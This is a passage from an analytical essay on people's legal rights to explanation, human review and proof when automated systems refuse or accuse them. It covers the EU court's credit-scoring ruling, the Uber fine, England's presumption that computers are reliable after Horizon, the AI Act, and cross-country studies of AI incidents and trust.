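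CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who proposed that the agency disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would let CK check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court then asked the EU court what the law required.

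The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives a person in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" so that she can contest the decision. The agency must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

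Suppose an agency gives 10 points for each year at the same address, up to 50, and 40 points for no missed payments. It rejects anyone who scores below 70. An applicant with two recorded years and no missed payments scores 60, so the agency tells her that one more year would have changed the decision. If she has lived there for five years, she knows that her file is wrong and can prove it with an old electricity bill. But if two years is correct, the explanation does not help her judge whether people who moved recently pay less reliably, or whether a year at an address should be worth 10 points.

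The ruling is stronger on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a business secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something confidential must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge in Wisconsin saw a risk score calculated with a secret formula, had no comparable procedure. The European procedure partly answers the objection that explanations can be false. CK may never see the formula, but a judge with access to it and an expert's help could compare it with what the agency told CK.

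This answer came more than five years after her first court victory, partly because the EU court put her case on hold until it had decided SCHUFA's. Even then, the national court still had to decide the dispute, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would spend that long on a contract worth €120 a year. The ruling is mostly useful in later cases, where applicants can cite it from the start.

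### Access to the code

Courts have sometimes gone further when the software belongs to the state. In 2019 Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, ruled for teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts far from where they had asked to work. It held that people must be able to learn how such a system works, including its priorities and the data it uses. Later that year it held that a software supplier's confidentiality was not a reason to withhold this information. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the transparency group Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills.

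These rulings are consistent with the EU court's view that a formula is not an explanation, because formulas and explanations serve different readers. A pensioner refused a discount needs to know which fact about her was decisive. A group such as Civio can check the code for a rule that the program applies wrongly to everybody. Nobody outside the government could do this in Telangana, because the state withheld Samagra Vedika's code. The code would still not reveal errors in the data, such as a mistyped name.

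### A human who can change the result

An explanation helps CK only if someone with the power to change the decision listens to her. Article 22 doesn't require this reviewer to be independent, so the reviewer may work for the company that refused her. It also doesn't set out what the reviewer must examine. In draft guidance described by PPC Land, the Dutch authority argues that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when they should.

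On 21 August 2026 the same authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the largest penalty so far for making decisions without human involvement. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber committed two violations by making fully automated decisions about drivers and not sufficiently informing them that it was doing so. Uber has since stopped both practices.

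*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains which of Uber's decisions counted as automated. Software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

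Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspected of fraud. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, less than half the legal maximum of 4%.

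Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final judgment when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. The fine may still be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then. Two earlier Dutch fines against Uber, which arose from the same French complaint, are also still in dispute.

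The fine was for decisions that no human had looked at, so it does not establish that any of the drivers were innocent of fraud. The drivers don't receive the money, but the Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. A court might then have to examine what they lost.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule that Uber was fined under. The change would let a company automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could make it. PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. Elsewhere, rules are moving closer to the current European model. In 2026 Kenya's data regulator required organisations to send challenges to a human who can reverse the outcome. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with a right to correct wrong data and to appeal to a human where feasible, but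 legislators postponed it in 2025.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 does not protect someone refused by an official who considered the software's advice and then followed it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of these decisions because its duties depend on the system's purpose. Its high-risk category includes software that assesses creditworthiness, selects job applicants, determines eligibility for public benefits or helps judges apply the law.

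Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

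These duties are sensible, but awareness may not achieve much, since a course on evaluating AI critically did not protect physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. A bank could also meet a training requirement in an afternoon and still give its staff 40 files an hour, which is too many to review carefully. Authority and support seem more promising because they affect what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system.

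Article 86 of the AI Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would help a loan applicant even if the loan officer read the score and then made his own decision. It covers legal software used by judges, but not most AI in medical devices, which the Act regulates through product law, or safety components of critical infrastructure such as the gas supply. Patients and people living near such infrastructure would have to rely on other laws.

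The AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers would follow were not ready. The duties will now apply from December 2027 to systems classified by their use, such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification of uses, so it is unlikely to help applicants much before December 2027.

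### Who has to prove that the computer was wrong

The outcome in court may depend on who has to prove what. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it handled CK's data lawfully, so she does not have to show that it failed to. But this rule covers only the handling of her data, and a lawful process can still produce a bad prediction. A company that has explained the score and given her a proper review may still refuse her, because nobody has a general right to a phone contract.

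EU discrimination law gives more help to people who suspect bias. If an applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination based on ethnic origin, for example, the company must prove there was none. To establish such facts, she would usually need figures on how the software treated other applicants, which an individual rarely has.

When prosecutors rely on a computer record, courts in England start from the opposite position and presume that the computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have. If there is, the party relying on the record must prove that the computer was working. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how this presumption replaced an earlier rule in 2000. Under that rule, a party that wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any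 fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repealing the rule in 1997.

Routine prosecutions for driving offences now depend on computer records. Under the old rule, every defendant could make the prosecution prove that the computer had worked properly, which would make many simple cases slow and expensive. The presumption is reasonable where faults are rare and a defendant who suspects one can investigate it.

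Neither condition held for the managers of Post Office branches. Horizon, an accounting system the Post Office introduced in 1999, showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office prosecuted them for theft and fraud, and courts convicted more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The Post Office had also argued for the change in the evidence rule. Managers could say that the computer was wrong, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have proved it. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* says that rebutting the presumption is frequently "insurmountable", particularly when a large institution runs the system.

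The presumption that the computer worked also relies on how often the software is right overall, but courts need to know how often it is right when it reports a shortfall. Suppose 12,000 branches produce accounts every month, or 144,000 sets a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set out of 1,000. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it still produces 144 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 200 real ones, the presumption is wrong for 42% of the branches with a shortfall, which are the only branches courts see.

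Green (2023) argues in *Computer says guilty* that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice if it is unrealistic or if nobody can realistically rebut it. Still, the old rule might not have protected the managers. Fujitsu's witnesses testified that Horizon was reliable, and a court might have accepted that as proof. The Post Office also failed to disclose known faults to defendants. A different burden of proof helps only if the party with the records has to produce them.

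The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with both problems. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

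| Rule | Who has to prove what | What shifts the burden |
|---|---|---|
| English criminal courts before 2000 | The party using a computer record proves that the computer worked | Nothing |
| English criminal courts since 2000 | The court presumes that the computer worked | Evidence that it may not have |
| GDPR | The organisation demonstrates that it handled the data lawfully | Nothing |
| EU product liability from December 2026 | The injured person proves the defect and that it caused the harm | Failure to disclose evidence, or excessive difficulty if a defect is likely |

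A patient harmed after a sepsis model failed to raise an alarm could use the directive to obtain the company's test results. But missing some cases does not by itself make a model defective. A court would have to decide whether the model was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and it may need independent validation studies to do so.

The directive would not help CK, because it compensates death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused contract. The Commission had proposed another directive to make fault by AI companies and users easier to prove in other kinds of cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The law therefore gives people much less help in proving a claim when software turns them down than when it injures them.

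English reform has moved slowly. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of AI, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and in September 2026 the government was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

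### Individual challenges or better systems

Legal scholars disagree about whether the right to contest is worth developing. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend it in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), arguing that a challenge can correct errors and also respects people by giving them a say in decisions about their lives. But they criticize Europe for creating the right without specifying how a challenge should work. American law on credit card bills is much more specific. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the bank must resolve the matter within 90 days. She does not have to pay the disputed sum in the meantime, whereas Robodebt's victims had to start repaying unless they could disprove the debt.

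Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) questions the preference for human review. People are biased and opaque too, and a machine's faults tend to affect whole groups, so Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might be easier to justify. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% chance of missing payments do miss them. The evidence from American bail hearings supports his doubt about human review, since about 90% of judges appeared to do worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

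But those judges mostly decided before the defence had contributed anything. Someone who contests a decision can bring information that the software never had, which gives a human reviewer a better chance of improving on it. They can also point out errors in their own file, which a calibration test can easily miss. Suppose 1,000 applicants are each given a 20% risk of missing payments, but 20 of them have that score only because the agency recorded other people's debts against their names, and their real risk is 5%. The auditor would expect 200 people to miss payments and would find about 197. Chance alone often moves the total by a dozen, so the auditor would see nothing wrong, but each of those 20 applicants could identify the mistake as soon as they saw their file.

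Calibration is also hard to measure for the people who most need protection. CK was refused a contract, so nobody could observe whether she would have paid, just as nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have come to court. An agency can track the applicants whom companies accept, but it has to extrapolate for those they refuse. A regulator could have this measured directly, at some financial cost, by requiring lenders to accept a small random sample of people below the cutoff and record how many pay.

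A different criticism is that explanations rarely let anyone tell whether a decision was wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. A person can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but cannot check a prediction about next year's payments by reading the reasons for it. The applicant with two years at her address could understand her refusal completely and still not know if it was justified.

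This is a good argument against relying on explanations to find bad formulas, but a weaker one against explaining decisions at all. An explanation lets people check the facts about themselves, and Bismillah Bee needed only one fact, that the car belonged to somebody else. An explanation can also expose a rule that is unlawful regardless of its accuracy. Robodebt's victims could have defeated its averaging much earlier if they had known that the department was using it and that a tribunal had already rejected it.

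People can use individual rights to change a whole system if someone brings their cases together. The Uber investigation began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French authority in 2020. The Dutch authority then investigated how Uber treated drivers generally. This took six years, but none of the drivers had to prove that his own deactivation was a mistake. In Britain, hundreds of wrongly convicted branch managers had still not cleared their names years after the High Court found in 2019 that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Many did not want to face another court. In 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions by statute, without waiting for them to appeal.

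## What cross-country data show

If rights like those in European law make automated recommendations safer, countries with strong courts and regulators should have fewer harmful errors for the same amount of AI use. To test this, researchers would need to measure the quality of institutions and the harm from AI in many countries. They have several measures of institutions, all with known faults. No public dataset appears to record this harm, so researchers have used counts of reported incidents.

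### How researchers measure institutions

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate more than 200 countries and territories on political voice and accountability, stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. The compilers combine dozens of existing sources, such as surveys of households and firms and assessments by business-risk consultancies. They give more weight to sources whose ratings correlate with one another, and they publish a margin of error for each score.

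The World Justice Project, an American nonprofit, bases its Rule of Law Index on its own surveys of the public and legal experts in more than 140 countries. It asks, for example, whether regulators enforce their rules and whether ordinary people can afford to go to court. These questions relate more closely to audit and appeal than a general rating of government does.

Both indices rely heavily on opinions. The political scientists Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in 2007 that people rate a government more highly after economic growth, so a governance score may partly measure prosperity. Sources can also agree because their authors read the same news, and such agreement is a poor reason to give them more weight. The six World Bank ratings rise and fall together so closely that a researcher can hardly separate the effect of courts from that of, say, political stability. Many countries'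 margins of error overlap, so small differences in rank mean little.

A national score also hides differences within a country, such as those between factories under the old and new audit rules in Gujarat.

### Studies of reported AI incidents

Park, Kim and Kim (2025) came closest to addressing this question in *AI literacy for safe deployment*, which covers 62 countries from 2014 to 2024. They took incident counts from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, and compared the counts with two parts of the Tortoise Global AI Index, one for a country's AI talent and one for its "operating environment", meaning the institutional and regulatory conditions for using AI responsibly.

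Countries with more talent had more reported incidents, probably because they used AI more and noticed more of its failures. The link was weaker where the operating environment was more mature. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected incidents) = a + b × talent + c × environment + d × talent × environment

where b is positive and d is negative. Suppose b is 0.5 and d is −0.3. One more point of talent then goes with 65% more incidents in a country whose environment scores 0, but only 22% more where it scores 1.

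We would expect this pattern if good rules prevented failures, but also if companies in well-regulated countries resolved problems before journalists heard of them. The operating environment concerns AI specifically, so the result does not show that courts or good government in general make a difference.

Niu (2026) found in *The Chancellor Trap* that countries with more capable states and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024, after adjustment for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu favours the explanation that a competent bureaucracy can absorb failures internally, so fewer become public even if the underlying risk stays the same. Australia's Robodebt scheme fits this explanation in its first years, when tribunal rulings against it stayed out of public view. Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe and says it does not estimate safety.

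*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares 480 incidents with European and American rules. Compliance with the EU's AI Act was 17 times as high when an organisation's own monitoring had detected the incident. Since every case in the sample is a failure, the comparison can't show whether monitoring prevents failures. Organisations that monitor their systems may also be more careful in other ways, and the paper warns of selection bias.

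In a test reported by the World Bank, researchers asked four leading language models questions that citizens in 166 countries might have about 20 public services, such as how to renew an identity card. The models did better on countries that the United Nations rates highly for digital government. They also did better on English-speaking countries, even after the researchers controlled for income and government readiness. AI therefore seems more reliable where digital government is stronger. This is probably because those governments publish clear information online for the models to use, which has little to do with audits or appeals.

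None of this work measures how often AI advice is wrong in hospitals, courts or welfare offices, or how much harm follows, so it cannot show whether countries with stronger institutions use AI more safely.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × error rate × share of errors that become public

Suppose Country A has strong institutions and Country B has weak ones:

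| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with AI | 10 million | 1 million |
| Share with a harmful error | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful errors | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Share that become public | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 3 |

Country A reports 33 times as many incidents, although a decision made with AI is only a third as likely to do harm there.

Researchers rarely know how much people use AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* contrasts most AI with self-driving cars, for which regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. Nobody keeps a similar count of deepfakes, or of prescriptions written with AI advice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Recorded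 incidents rose 55%, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell.

The share of errors that become public depends on journalists, courts and auditors. But strong courts can also keep incidents hidden, because a company's record of a harm may become evidence in a lawsuit against it. The AI Incident Database cites fear of liability as a reason companies do not share what they know. Strong courts may therefore make newspapers better informed and companies more secretive, and it is hard to predict which effect is larger.

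Compulsory reporting would make the counts more comparable, but few governments are close to having it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern the most advanced AI and found significant gaps in incident reporting. Fewer than 30% had arrangements for sharing cases and warnings across borders.

### Which safeguards governments have

Data on safeguards are better than data on harm. The World Bank surveyed government agencies in 24 low- and lower-middle-income economies and 33 richer ones about their use of AI. About 80% of the poorer group had only basic methods of evaluating their AI's performance, or none. Basic methods meant tracking a project's progress and measuring how much staff used the software. A government that uses only these methods will notice if officials stop using a system, but not if its advice is wrong. More advanced methods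 included independent audits and assessments of service quality.

Some staff use AI at work before their employers set rules for it. A UNESCO survey cited by the World Bank covered 560 judicial workers in 96 countries. It found that 44% had used AI tools at work, but only 9% had received guidance on how to do so.

Laws have spread further than the ability to enforce them. Almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database of digital trade rules have a data protection law, but only 43 require organisations to tell people when a decision about them is automated.

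The World Bank assessed how 53 economies protect personal data, comparing each with a minimum set of laws and practices. Countries at every income level had fairly good laws but fell short on implementing and enforcing them. The assessment did not cover rules specific to AI. It relied on answers from regulators, who might overstate their performance to look competent or understate it to get a bigger budget. Most of the economies were in Europe and Central Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

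Inadequate funding is part of the problem. In low-income countries, 43% of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. But rich countries also struggle to enforce rules against foreign companies. Italy's regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, and the World Bank reports that the fine remains unenforced and that the company has not deleted the data. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the country, a threat that small countries can't easily ignore.

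These figures measure protection rather than safety, and Robodebt showed that a country with protections can still use a harmful system. A government that evaluates nothing might still buy a good system, or avoid harm because it hardly uses AI. But the figures suggest that many poorer governments would not know which of these was true of them.

### Trust in more and less democratic countries

The broadest cross-country survey of attitudes to AI questioned 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought that AI needed more regulation. Trust was generally higher in developing countries than in rich ones.

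Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the survey's national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. More democratic countries had less favourable attitudes. For each additional point of democracy, the averages changed as follows, on scales of up to seven points:

| Attitude | Without controls | With controls for population, income and AI literacy |
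|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.04 (not significant) |

With all the controls, a country five points more democratic would score only about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower, and for trust itself that difference could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with AI seems to matter more than democracy. Adding people's knowledge of AI, skill in using it and training to the analysis raised the share of variation in acceptance it explained from 49% to 88%.

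Democracy also differs from the rule of law, since a country can hold fair elections and still have slow or corrupt courts. However, the results were similar with another index that gives weight to legal limits on government. They also held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which combine low democracy scores with very favourable attitudes.

The OECD asked people in its mostly rich member countries about AI in government. In its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35% of respondents were not confident that AI would achieve any of six good outcomes. People were more confident that it would improve services (43%) or cut costs (42%) than that it would treat people fairly (35%) or protect their personal information (32%).

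People who trusted their public institutions were more optimistic about AI, but countries with high trust were not necessarily more optimistic. For example, suppose 80% of people in one country trust the government, and 40% of those who do are optimistic about its use of AI, compared with 20% of the rest. In another country, 40% trust the government, and 60% of those who do are optimistic, compared with 30% of the rest. Trusting people are twice as likely to be optimistic in both countries, but the less trusting country is more optimistic overall, by 42% to 36%. The pattern among individuals therefore does not show that a government can make its population more optimistic about AI by building stronger institutions.

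### What people want from a decision they can't check

Unlike a survey of national averages, an experiment can test whether safeguards affect trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some read about human officials, others read about AI with practical advantages, and the rest read about AI with the same advantages and one of three problems: officials could not understand its decisions, the government could no longer manage without it, or people could not fully contest its decisions.

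Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but also made people feel slightly less in control of important decisions. When the text mentioned a problem, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.1 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

People evidently care about being able to contest a decision once someone points out that they can't. But nobody in the experiment read about AI with a working right of appeal, so it is unclear how much such a safeguard would restore trust. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AI, because participants who read about human officials did not get a paragraph on the problems with them.

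### Why trust may be highest where protection is weakest

The experiment suggests that people with weaker protection might trust AI more partly because they have heard less about what can go wrong. If no court or journalist had been able to expose Robodebt, Australians might have gone on trusting the system. The freedom to expose failures would then make incidents more visible and lower trust, so a well-governed country would look worse on both measures. Nobody has tested this across countries.

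Kiss and Rosa-García suggest psychological reasons. People who have long lived with opaque decisions may stop expecting explanations, or they may defend the institutions they have and extend that tolerance to AI. Some may also prefer a machine to officials they distrust.

Other explanations do not involve weak protection. People in poorer countries may simply have more to gain from AI, for example where a clinic has no doctor. The 47-country survey also used online panels, which probably overrepresent educated people who like technology in countries where many people are offline. National loyalty could matter too. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) found that, among 405 mostly young Chinese users of both DeepSeek and ChatGPT, those with more trust in institutions felt stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, and that this advantage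 weakened when institutional trust was lower. Confidence in AI may therefore partly reflect confidence in the state behind it, whether or not that state protects users well.

"Trust" may mean different things in different places. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes African traditions in which trust is a moral relationship that people build over time, whereas European policy treats trustworthiness as a property that experts can certify. Two people who both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 may therefore be making different judgements.

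People who know a country's institutions well may also be less confident than the general public. The 34 lawyers who took part in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* had limited confidence that Nigeria's institutions could govern AI. Most were volunteers from an online group of about 400, so their views may not be typical even of lawyers.

### Separating institutions from income

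Even perfect data on harm would leave a problem, because countries with strong courts are usually rich. They also have better hospitals, more accurate records and better-trained staff, all of which could reduce AI errors without any help from the law. Researchers can control for income, but they then have to rely on the few countries where income and institutions diverge. If the correlation between the two is r, the number of countries needed for an equally precise estimate grows by a factor of

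1 / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, a study would need about 2.8 times as many countries, so one that would otherwise need 50 would need about 140. Many of those countries hardly use AI in high-stakes work.

Countries also choose which systems to buy. A government with a capable regulator may buy safer software, or it may use software for riskier tasks because it expects to catch the errors. To find out what the institutions contribute after the purchase, researchers would have to compare places that use the same software.

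### A study that could give an answer

Suppose a country plans to introduce one program for checking who qualifies for food aid. Researchers randomly choose half of its districts to receive the program first. Separately, they choose half of all districts, with and without the program, where an independent officer must visit a family before its aid stops. Six months later, investigators who do not know which rules applied visit a random sample of families in every district, including families that never complained. They might find these shares of eligible families wrongly left without aid:

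| | Usual review | Independent visit first |
|---|---|---|
| Without the program | 6% | 5% |
| With the program | 10% | 4% |

In this example, the program raises errors by 4 points under the usual review and lowers them by 1 point when an officer visits first. The 5-point difference measures how much the visits improve the program's safety. If the visits only improved welfare decisions in general, they would reduce errors by the same amount with and without the program. The investigators should also count ineligible families who receive aid, because otherwise an officer who approved everyone would appear to make no errors.

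Random assignment would make the groups of districts similar in income and administration, much as it did for the factories in Gujarat. The investigators would look for errors themselves, so the count would not depend on how free the press was. They would also know how many decisions the program had influenced, which incident databases do not record.

The study would have to be large. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. A co-author estimated that the trial of AI advice in Nairobi's clinics needed about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful benefit, so a similar test of review rules there might need more than 500,000. Welfare decisions would be more practical to study first because errors may be much more common than treatment failures were in those clinics. Researchers would still need many districts,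 since families in one district share officials.

One such trial could show that a particular safeguard works, but not that it needs the rule of law behind it, because all the districts would have the same national courts. Researchers could repeat the trial in several countries to see whether the visits help less where officials can ignore the visitor's report without being punished. Ten countries would provide only ten observations of national institutions, but the trials would measure the effect on harm in each country instead of counting news stories.

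Researchers could run a cheaper test with companies that use the same software in many countries. If a lender uses one credit scoring system inside and outside the EU, they could compare how its errors change in each place after the AI Act's main duties take effect in December 2027. They would need access to the lender's records, including results for a random sample of applicants accepted with scores below the cutoff. They would also have to start measuring before the duties apply and record any changes the lender made to the software only for the EU.
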